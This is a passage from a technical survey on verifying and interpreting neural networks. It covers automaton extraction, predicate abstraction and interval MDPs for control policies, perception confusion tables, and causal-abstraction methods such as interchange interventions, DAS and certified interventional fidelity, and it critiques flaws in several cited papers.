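where η is the error from truncating the SVD and C depends on θ, the vocabulary size and the number of states. They give only a sketch of the proof and no value for C. They also extend the bound to strings of any length by assuming that long strings are rare in the target distribution. This is not enough, because the automaton could still give long strings large weights.

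The method requires too much computation for real language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives about 1.25 × 10^14 strings of up to three tokens. The Hankel matrix has a row and a column for each string, so it has about 1.6 × 10^28 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with length, and they have not implemented the method.

### Testing whether a model matches an automaton

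The same paper proposes a statistical test of whether a language model's output distribution is within distance ε of a known automaton's. The test draws samples from the language model, checks that few exceed a cut-off length, and compares the two distributions on the shorter strings.

The formula for the cut-off is wrong. The automaton should generate strings longer than the cut-off with a total probability below ε/3. For the one-state automaton above and ε = 0.3, this limit is 0.1. The formula gives a cut-off of one symbol, but the automaton generates longer strings with probability 0.9², or 81%. The formula uses the logarithm of 1 − 0.9 instead of the logarithm of 0.9, and the correct cut-off is 21 symbols.

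The theorem is also too strong. According to it, the test accepts, with high probability, whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε. But the comparison on short strings can only distinguish distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. If the two distributions differ by 0.9ε, all of it on short strings, the test should accept under the theorem but may reject, because the comparison guarantees nothing between ε/3 and ε. The proof misses this case because it subtracts the largest possible difference on long strings from the total, even when the actual difference there is zero.

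A corrected theorem would leave a gap between the distances that the test must accept and those it must reject. The test would still need far too many samples. For strings of up to three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives about 4 trillion samples, up to a constant factor.

### Hidden Markov models that control output

A hidden Markov model can help control what a language model writes. Developers first train it on text sampled from the language model, a form of distillation. Suppose the output must contain a particular word. At each step, the hidden Markov model can efficiently calculate how likely each possible next token is to lead to a text that contains the word. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each token by this likelihood, so it never chooses a token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy.

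The finished text is then certain to contain the word. If the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly, the text is less natural but still meets the constraint. The guarantee applies only to the combined system and the stated constraint, not to how the language model behaves on its own.

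## Discrete models of neural controllers and perception

A neural network that drives a car or chooses a robot's next move works in a loop, because each action changes the input that the network receives next. The simplest check, step-wise verification, ignores this loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes it as testing whether the network chooses an unsafe action in a given state, without considering what happens afterwards. For example, a verifier might prove that a network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and slowing by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop, so it can crash even though the proof is correct.

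To rule out the crash, we need a model that includes the car's motion as well as the network. The standard choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action has fixed probabilities for the next state. A policy chooses an action in every state, and here the network is the policy. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. In the first chain of the previous section, a system in trouble failed half the time and otherwise returned to its starting state. If it could also shut down safely, a policy that always shuts down would never fail, while one that always carries on would have the 5.3% failure probability calculated there.

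Choices in an MDP can also represent missing detail. If a simplified model does not determine which of several things happens next, it can include all of them as choices, and the model checker computes the worst-case result over those choices.

### Grouping states by predicates

Most systems have too many states to list, so predicate abstraction groups states by which of a few statements, called predicates, are true. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this idea to ReLU networks that choose actions in planning problems.

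Suppose a system has two whole-number variables, x and y, between 0 and 5, and is unsafe when x < y. The only predicate, x ≥ y, splits the states into a safe group and an unsafe one. One action lowers x by 1 and is available whenever x ≥ y. This action leads from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so without a policy the abstraction has a transition from the safe group to the unsafe one. Suppose the network chooses this action only when ReLU(x − y) is above 0.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x must then be at least y + 1, so x ≥ y still holds after the action. The transition disappears, which proves the policy safe from every start state in the safe group.

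The method finds the transitions with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each pair of groups and each action, the solver looks for a state in the first group where the network chooses that action and that action leads to a state in the second group. The conditions describe every neuron and require the chosen action to have the highest output.

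A general-purpose solver is slow on these queries, so the method first lets the variables take fractional values in order to use Marabou, a faster network verifier. If no fractional solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either. In the example, x = 1.6 and y = 1 is a fractional solution, because the action lowers x to 0.6. Branch-and-bound then treats x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 as separate cases and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

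If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. A path may be spurious, however, because successive steps can rely on different states in the same group. Suppose y is always 1, x starts at 5, and a second policy lowers x until it reaches 2 and then stops. The policy would also lower x from 1, although x never reaches 1. Because 5 and 1 are in the same group, the abstraction contains a path to the unsafe group. Adding the predicate x ≥ 2 separates 5 from 1 and removes the path. In the 2022 work, users supplied the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this refinement.

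The 2022 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. In block-stacking problems with six and eight blocks, the method proved the policies safe once it had all the predicates except those about the cost of moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups safe. On a racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which made the model no simpler than the system. Listing every reachable state took less than a second on the racetrack but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

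With many predicates, verifying the system with its network was often faster than verifying it without one, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states. However, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task.

### Adding probabilities to the predicates

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to actions with random outcomes. With random outcomes, a policy is unsafe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a chosen limit for some start state and some way of settling the remaining choices.

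A counterexample is now a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit, rather than a single path. This means it can be spurious in a new way. Suppose two paths, each with probability 0.3, begin in the same group but from different states. The abstraction adds these probabilities to get 0.6, although the total from any single start state is at most 0.3. Refinement then splits the starting group.

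The method can also estimate the probability itself by narrowing lower and upper bounds until they are at most five percentage points apart. It did this within 12 hours on 16 of 32 test problems. It took about two hours to show that the worst-case probability for one policy, with 64 neurons per layer and four blocks to stack, lies between 17% and 19%.

That 19% was the lowest upper bound for any tested policy. Ten of the 16 completed analyses found a worst-case probability of at least 95%, partly because the authors had changed the tasks to make random events dangerous. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure how unsafe a small policy is, but it certified none as low-risk. On ten of the unfinished problems, the bounds were still 10% and 100%. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers did much worse, solving only one of the 32 problems.

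### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Sometimes we know a transition probability only to within a range. In the chain from the previous section, S leads to R with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes. Suppose that R now leads to failure with probability p instead of 0.5, and otherwise back to S. The same calculation as before gives the probability of eventually failing from S:

s = p / (9 + p).

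If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, s lies between 0.4/9.4 (about 4.3%) and 0.6/9.6 (about 6.3%). These bounds hold even if p changes within its interval from one visit to the next. An interval MDP has such a range on every transition, and the model checker finds the combination of choices and probabilities that makes failure most likely.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval MDPs to verify networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The method divides a continuous state space into cells. Within a cell, the network may choose "accelerate" with probability 0.2 at one point and 0.5 at another, so the cell gets an interval that contains both. If the interval is wider than a chosen limit, the method splits the cell.

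To find the interval, an optimisation program bounds the network's raw score for each action over the whole cell. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and the other scores are at their minimums. The upper bound should therefore use the other actions' lowest scores, but the published formula uses 1 minus those scores. If two actions always score 0, each has probability 0.5, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.27. This is probably a misprint, but the guarantee holds only if the software uses the correct formula.

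The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The method does not give a matching lower bound, partly because a whole cell counts as failed if any state in it is a failure state. A high upper bound may therefore mean only that the cells are too coarse. In one benchmark, a network keeps a car behind another car for seven steps, and the bound depends heavily on the settings:

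| Shape of cells | Widest interval allowed | Reuses larger cells it has already explored | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 8.4% | 85 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 4.0% | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 min |

The method also proved that a network playing with a bouncing ball never fails within 20 steps. For a network that balances a pendulum, it covered only six steps and showed that the probability of failure is at most 5.7%. These were usually the longest horizons it could check in three hours, so the results apply only to a short period.

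### Learning the discrete model

The methods described so far need equations or rules for the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez do without them in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) by learning a discrete model from recorded behaviour. One part of the system assigns each continuous state to a discrete one, while others learn the transition probabilities and a simpler policy.

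The guarantee depends on how well the learned model predicts the next step. If, from every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one, then its probability for any event over k steps is off by at most k·ε. With ε = 0.001, the error is at most two percentage points over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps the bound is useless. In practice, ε is estimated from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. The model can also have a low average error over the states that the policy usually visits but be inaccurate in rare states, where accidents may be more likely.

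*Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models* (2025) presents a method for building discrete models of networks that predict how a physical system will move, and applies it to a network trained on human handwriting movements. The method divides the relevant region into cells. For each cell, it computes a set containing every state the network can predict from there, then adds a transition to every cell that the set touches. If the model has no path to a forbidden cell, the network never predicts a state in that cell. But a path to a desired cell doesn't prove that the network can reach it, because some transitions may be spurious. Any proof also covers only the network's predictions, which may differ from how the physical system moves.

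### Using a decision tree as the controller

VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a decision tree to imitate a network. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes the procedure. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree in the environment and record the states it reaches.
2. Find the action that the network would choose in each of those states.
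3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds and draw a training sample that favours states where a bad action is costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

The best tree from all the rounds is the final policy. Running the tree matters because its mistakes can lead to states that the network would rarely visit. The weight of a state in step 3 is the network's estimate of that state's value minus its estimate of the value after the worst action. If the worst action lowers the estimated value by 10 points in one state and 0.1 in another, the first state gets 100 times the weight.

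A developer can discard the network and use the tree as the controller. Any property proved for the tree then applies to the system in use, even if the tree imitates the network imperfectly, though it may perform worse. If the network stays in control, the proof does not cover it, because the network and the tree may choose different actions.

The trees are not always easy to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of DAgger, an earlier imitation method, but that better trees of the same size exist. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person cannot work through the rules behind a deep tree's decisions unaided, even though a computer can list them. VIPER also requires a finite list of actions, so it can choose between "left" and "right"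 but cannot set an exact steering angle.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Many controllers rely on another network to interpret images. Verifying this network inside the control loop would require a model of every possible image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network confuses one situation with another.

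They studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, it estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading. The authors sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three, then counted the network's answers on 11,108 images. The table for heading is:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
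|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A Markov chain combines these percentages, used as transition probabilities, with simple rules for the controller and the plane's motion. The chain's size depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network. The model checker PRISM can compute the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) or turns too far (more than 35 degrees).

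The published code is simple enough to work through by hand. A plane that is on the line and heading straight turns right with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies the heading as left and the controller corrects for it. Within three moves, the plane leaves the taxiway with probability 0.9% and turns too far with probability 1.7%. These figures describe the simplified model, not a real aircraft, because a single wrong turn in the model moves the plane from the centre into the next distance class.

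Another experiment added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activations match a pattern associated with errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for distance. In the three-move calculation, the guard cuts the two failure probabilities to about 0.4% and 0.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can halve the risk because an accident usually takes several errors.

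### Allowing for error in the table

The percentages in the table are estimates. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the sample-size formula from the first section, we can be 99.9% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.33%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but to make this practical they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. Even then, the calculation could not handle more than three moves within two hours, while PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for 29 moves without intervals.

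Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put a confidence interval on each entry and check the resulting interval MDP. Their example is a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and estimate the detection probability in each. To have 95% confidence in the whole model with 20 bins, they need 99.75% confidence in each interval, so that the 20 chances of error add up to at most 5%.

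A confidence interval covers only the average detection probability within a bin. In the paper's simulated detector, this probability is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. With enough data, the interval for the bin between these distances might be 48% to 52%, which contains neither value. The method fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. In this example, the widened interval is about 24% to 76%. Narrower bins need less widening, but each has less data, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with.

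In the simulation, the safety bounds contained the true value for every bin width tested. Without the widening, they did so only for very narrow bins. But the guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection probability. Because the fitted curve and the simulated detector were both logistic, this test could hardly have revealed a failure of that assumption. A real detector might suddenly get worse at a particular distance, for example where a shadow falls across the obstacle.

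### When conditions change

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from one fixed distribution, so the table may be wrong at another airport or in different weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition and combines the results. This approach requires test images from every relevant condition.

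Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, check whether an existing model still applies in a new environment. They collect new data and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If this probability is high, the old safety bound probably still holds. They tested the method on a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb a hill, and report that it reliably detected a changed environment.

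However, the paper's confidence for the whole system is too high. It is the median of the states' confidences, which can be high even if almost half the states have none. The theorem requires the error rates to be within their intervals in every state at once. The method treats the states' error rates as independent, so even if each of the car model's 1,073 states had 99.9% confidence, the overall confidence would be only about 34%. The original intervals have a similar problem. The algorithm divides the permitted chance of error among the 11 possible estimates in one state but, unlike Cleaveland and colleagues, does not divide it among the states.

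### When errors persist

These models also assume that an error at one step does not make an error at the next step more likely. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images, and the car crashes if it misses five in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If instead the detector misses every image on the 10% of trips when the sun is low, and none on other trips, its overall error rate is still 10%, but the car crashes on one trip in ten.

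The model makes the same assumption about the guard on the taxiing system. If each image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. But in fog, the guard might reject every image, so the system would stop far more often than the model predicts. Confidence intervals also become too narrow when the test images are successive video frames, because a thousand nearly identical frames contain much less information than a thousand independent images.

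Interval MDPs help only a little, because they let the error rate change from step to step only within its interval. In the low-sun example, the miss rate is 0% on some trips and 100% on others, so an interval around 10% contains neither. A better solution is to make the lasting condition part of the state, with separate tables for low sun and normal light. The model then gives the correct answer of one in ten, but only if the developer knows that low sun matters and has labelled the test images for it.

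## Testing a symbolic algorithm by intervening on the network

A network can match a simple algorithm on every input and still compute its answers in a different way. For example, the formulas "(a and b) or c" and "(a or c) and (b or c)" agree on all eight combinations of a, b and c, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot reveal which one a network uses.

The difference appears only when we change an intermediate value. We can write p for "a and b" in the first formula and q for "a or c" in the second. For the input a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, both formulas give 1. If we then replace each intermediate value with the one it has when all three inputs are 0, p stays at 0 and the first formula still gives 1, but q drops from 1 to 0 and the second formula gives 0. A researcher who thinks that some part of a network holds q can make the same replacement there and see whether the output changes.

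### Causal models and alignments

To make such tests precise, researchers treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for instance by fixing q at 0, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

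An alignment links the network to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the standard definition. The alignment divides the network's variables into one group for each variable of the algorithm and one group for the rest. Each group except the last has a map from its activations to the values of the corresponding algorithm variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares x1 with x2, then x3 with x4, and then compares the two answers. In their hand-built network, two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which are equal only when x1 = x2. The alignment therefore maps these neurons to the variable "the first pair is the same", which is 1 when their activations are equal.

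The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

- intervene on the network, run it, and translate its state into the algorithm's variables;
- translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm.

In symbols,

τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i)),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Comparing outputs alone covers only the case with no intervention. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several competing definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of one condition of this form.

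### One interchange intervention

A program can add three numbers x, y and z by computing s = x + y and then outputting s + z. An interchange intervention on this program needs two inputs, a base and a source. The base (1, 2, 3) gives s = 3 and an output of 6, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives s = 9 and an output of 15. Copying s from the source run into the base run changes the base output to 9 + 3 = 12.

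To test a network, we run it on the source and record the activations aligned with s. We then run it on the base, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers compute the output. The network passes if it outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that these activations don't influence the answer, and 15 would suggest that they also encode z.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's.

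### Learning which direction to swap

Single neurons rarely match a variable this neatly. Suppose a network stores the partial sum s and the third number z in two neurons,

h1 = 0.6·s + 0.8·z and h2 = 0.8·s − 0.6·z,

and outputs 1.4·h1 + 0.2·h2, which equals s + z. The neurons' activations are (4.2, 0.6) on the base and (10.2, 3.6) on the source. Copying h1 alone gives 14.4, and copying h2 alone gives 6.6.

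The direction a = (0.6, 0.8) carries s and nothing else, so we can swap along that direction and keep the rest of the base state:

new state = base + (a · (source − base))·a.

The two states differ by (6, 3), and the dot product of this difference with a is 6. The new state is therefore (4.2, 0.6) + 6·(0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 5.4), and the output is 12, as the program predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to replace trying out groups of neurons one by one. The researcher freezes the network's weights, picks a layer and decides how many dimensions to swap. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of the layer's activations until swaps in the rotated space produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. DAS reached an IIA of 100% on two small tasks. One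 was hierarchical equality, for which Geiger and colleagues report that no alignment with whole neurons had worked.

### From Alpaca to current models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to a general-purpose language model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca on whether a price lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap.

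They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. Two check whether the price is above the lower bound, and one of these also checks the upper bound separately. Both reached an IIA of about 85% or more at the best locations, against about 50% for a random rotation. Of the other two, one uses the midpoint of the range and the other treats both bounds as one variable. These peaked at about 72%, against a random baseline of about 60%. This is reasonable evidence that Alpaca represented the comparison with the lower bound, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two algorithms, since both fit.

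Researchers still use DAS widely. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to grammar, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronoun choice. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because each candidate location needs its own training run. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first measures how simple swaps at each location change the output, then matches these effects to those of changing each variable in the algorithm. Running DAS only at the best matches took about a twentieth of the time on a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, at similar accuracy. That model has only about 2 billion parameters, so the speedup has not come with a move to much larger models.

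A search for an alignment can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to swap the carry digit when adding four-digit numbers. In two versions of a model, the swap produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. Results were similarly poor on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting was not the cause. The model may not represent the carry in this form, or the search may have missed it, as Wu and colleagues warn can happen when an alignment fails.

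### Almost any network can match any algorithm

A rotation is a modest transformation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and the variables to be swapped. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Under five assumptions, some map aligns any given algorithm with any given network perfectly on all interchange interventions:

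- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because every input produces a distinct network state, so a powerful enough map can recover the input from the state and compute any variables the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map has to turn the mixed variables back into a network state, and it can output one from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to have distinct states and be able to produce the required outputs.

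The theorem establishes only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On hierarchical equality, rotations reached high IIA in the early layers of a small network but much lower IIA in the third. Flexible nonlinear maps reached nearly 100% in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

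The results were more extreme on language models, where nonlinear maps reached an IIA of essentially 100% on untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the ball to", where the right answer is the name that has not been repeated. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these networks could not, so in practice the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

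For an algorithm that copies its first input before computing the answer, IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggested that those maps were not flexible enough for this algorithm.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear result therefore reflects something the model learned.

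But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and a linear search would miss a variable stored nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds three numbers using the neurons h1 = x + y + z and h2 = x + y − z, and outputs h1. The base and source from before give the states (6, 0) and (15, 3). Swapping the component along the diagonal between the two neurons' axes gives (12, 6) and the correct output, 12. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so the partial sum x + y has an IIA of 100%. Yet we could delete h2 without changing any answer, and the layer would then hold only the total.

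*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found similar cases in real language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that if both directions exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups, some linear map can combine them and pass the test. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

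One experiment looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, so copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should turn the answer into 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions succeeded, but three results suggest that the model doesn't use what it found:

- Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
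- The direction that separated carries from non-carries was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a genuine grammatical feature, the two could be aligned.
- The same method could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

The third result is the hardest to explain away. The first is weaker, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

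Wu and colleagues do not regard such cases as failures. Replying to an earlier example of this kind, they argued that a swap that reliably predicts and controls the output is useful even if it relies on a direction with no effect of its own. This is a reasonable defence of using the swap to control the output, but it does little to support the claim that the model adds by carrying.

### New inputs and untrained networks

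Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. In their view, nearly every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but most of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find the alignment. For example, a person who solves hierarchical equality by comparing pairs should still be able to solve it when arrows replace faces, and a useful alignment should still hold after the same change.

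Requiring a map to work on held-out inputs rules out some of the trained maps. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps had near-perfect IIA when the test reused the training names, but low IIA when it used different names. A held-out test is therefore stricter when its inputs differ more from the training inputs. Parasite features are harder to exclude this way. The carry map worked on held-out sums, and the swap in the three-number example works on all inputs.

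Researchers can also train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. This control undermined the easiest Markov-chain result in an earlier section. The random rotation in the Alpaca study is a weaker control because it omits the search for a good rotation, and a flexible map gains its advantage from that search.

### Several algorithms in one network

Even with simple maps, more than one explanation can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. For one network, which computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tested two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes any alignment that was just a narrower version of another.

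A second approach gave even more explanations. It first searches for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the outputs on its own, and then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. The same network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

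These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next. Two different algorithms are a more serious problem, since they describe different steps. Preferring the smallest explanation did not resolve this in their experiments. Someone who only needs to predict the effects of interventions can use any of several explanations that do so well, but someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer needs a reason to prefer one.

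### An average over sampled swaps

IIA is an average, so it depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher samples. If the carry is the same in the base and the source for half of all pairs, swapping it should not change the answer for those pairs. An alignment with activations that have no effect then scores 50% on a network that adds correctly. A fair test needs enough pairs for which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer.

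An average also doesn't show which swaps fail. An IIA of 95% could mean that every kind of swap fails occasionally, or that one kind, making up 5% of the sample, always fails. In the second case, a different algorithm may describe those inputs better, as the next section discusses. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports an alignment on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

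Researchers often check the IIA score as results come in, stop when it looks good, or concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. The sample-size formula from the first section doesn't apply in these cases, because it assumes a fixed number of random draws.

### Certified interventional fidelity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single score with a confidence bound that stays valid under such practices. The researcher first specifies the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. For IIA, the score records whether the network and the simpler model disagree after a swap. The bound applies to the average score over the two distributions.

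The bound must hold after all tests simultaneously so that the researcher can stop at any time. One way is to divide the permitted chance of error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²), so that the shares add up to δ. Mayr and colleagues used the same idea to test a series of extracted automata. After 2,000 tests at 95% confidence, the margin is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and checks the result only once.

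A second method gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value at odds that are fair if it is correct. In that case, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. We can discard any value against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the confidence interval.

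The researcher can also direct more tests towards suspected failures, as long as they weight each result correctly. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1% of the stated distribution. The researcher draws 70% of tests from that distribution and 30% from a second distribution, where this kind makes up half. Swaps of this kind then make up 0.7·1% + 0.3·50% = 15.7% of all tests, so each of their results gets a weight of 1/15.7, or about 0.064. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity.

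Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with versions that keep only some of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Each test swapped every remaining neuron with a fixed probability. The estimated IIA for versions that keep the neurons with the most variable activations was:

| Neurons kept | Each swapped with probability 0.5 | Each swapped with probability 0.1 |
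|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| 128 | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| 256 | 68.9% | 99.0% |

With the gentler swaps, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the 256-neuron version had an IIA of at least 90%, while dividing up δ took 1,141. The 128-neuron version, whose IIA is much closer to the threshold, needed 4,725 tests even with betting. With the harsher swaps, no reduced version qualified. The same model can score 69% or 99% depending on the swaps, so an IIA means very little without a description of them.

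The weighting keeps a search for failures from biasing the result, but directing the tests toward failures did not reduce the number needed in these experiments. Certifying the 256-neuron version took 131 tests instead of 64. In a separate experiment, showing that a poor model was below 70% took a median of 118 tests with a sampler that learned from earlier failures and 88 with ordinary random sampling.

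The same procedure works for circuits in language models. Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on completing sentences with the right name. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for that name that returned when the heads' activations on a corrupted prompt were replaced with those from an intact one. The estimates ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%. The 3-head circuit scored slightly higher than the 7-head one, but their margins of error, about half a percentage point, overlap, so the data don't support ranking them.

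A researcher who tries many alignments and reports the best one must also divide the allowed probability of error among all of them, as Cleaveland and colleagues did among their distance bins.

Asiaee says explicitly that the method estimates a score and does not establish whether the chosen model captures the network's causal structure. For the three-number network with the unused neuron h2, the method would, with enough tests, correctly certify an IIA above 99% for the partial sum. To find out that the network does not need the partial sum, we would have to delete h2 and see that every answer stays the same.

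## How much behaviour an interpretable model covers

A short explanation of a neural network usually fits only part of what the network does. Whoever builds the explanation can make it longer, accept more errors or narrow its claims, and several experiments have measured the drawbacks of each choice.

### Fidelity and the size of a tree

The oldest of these experiments fitted decision trees to a network's answers. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that asks the network to label as many artificial inputs as it needs. It always extends the tree at the node with the largest value of

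(share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node),

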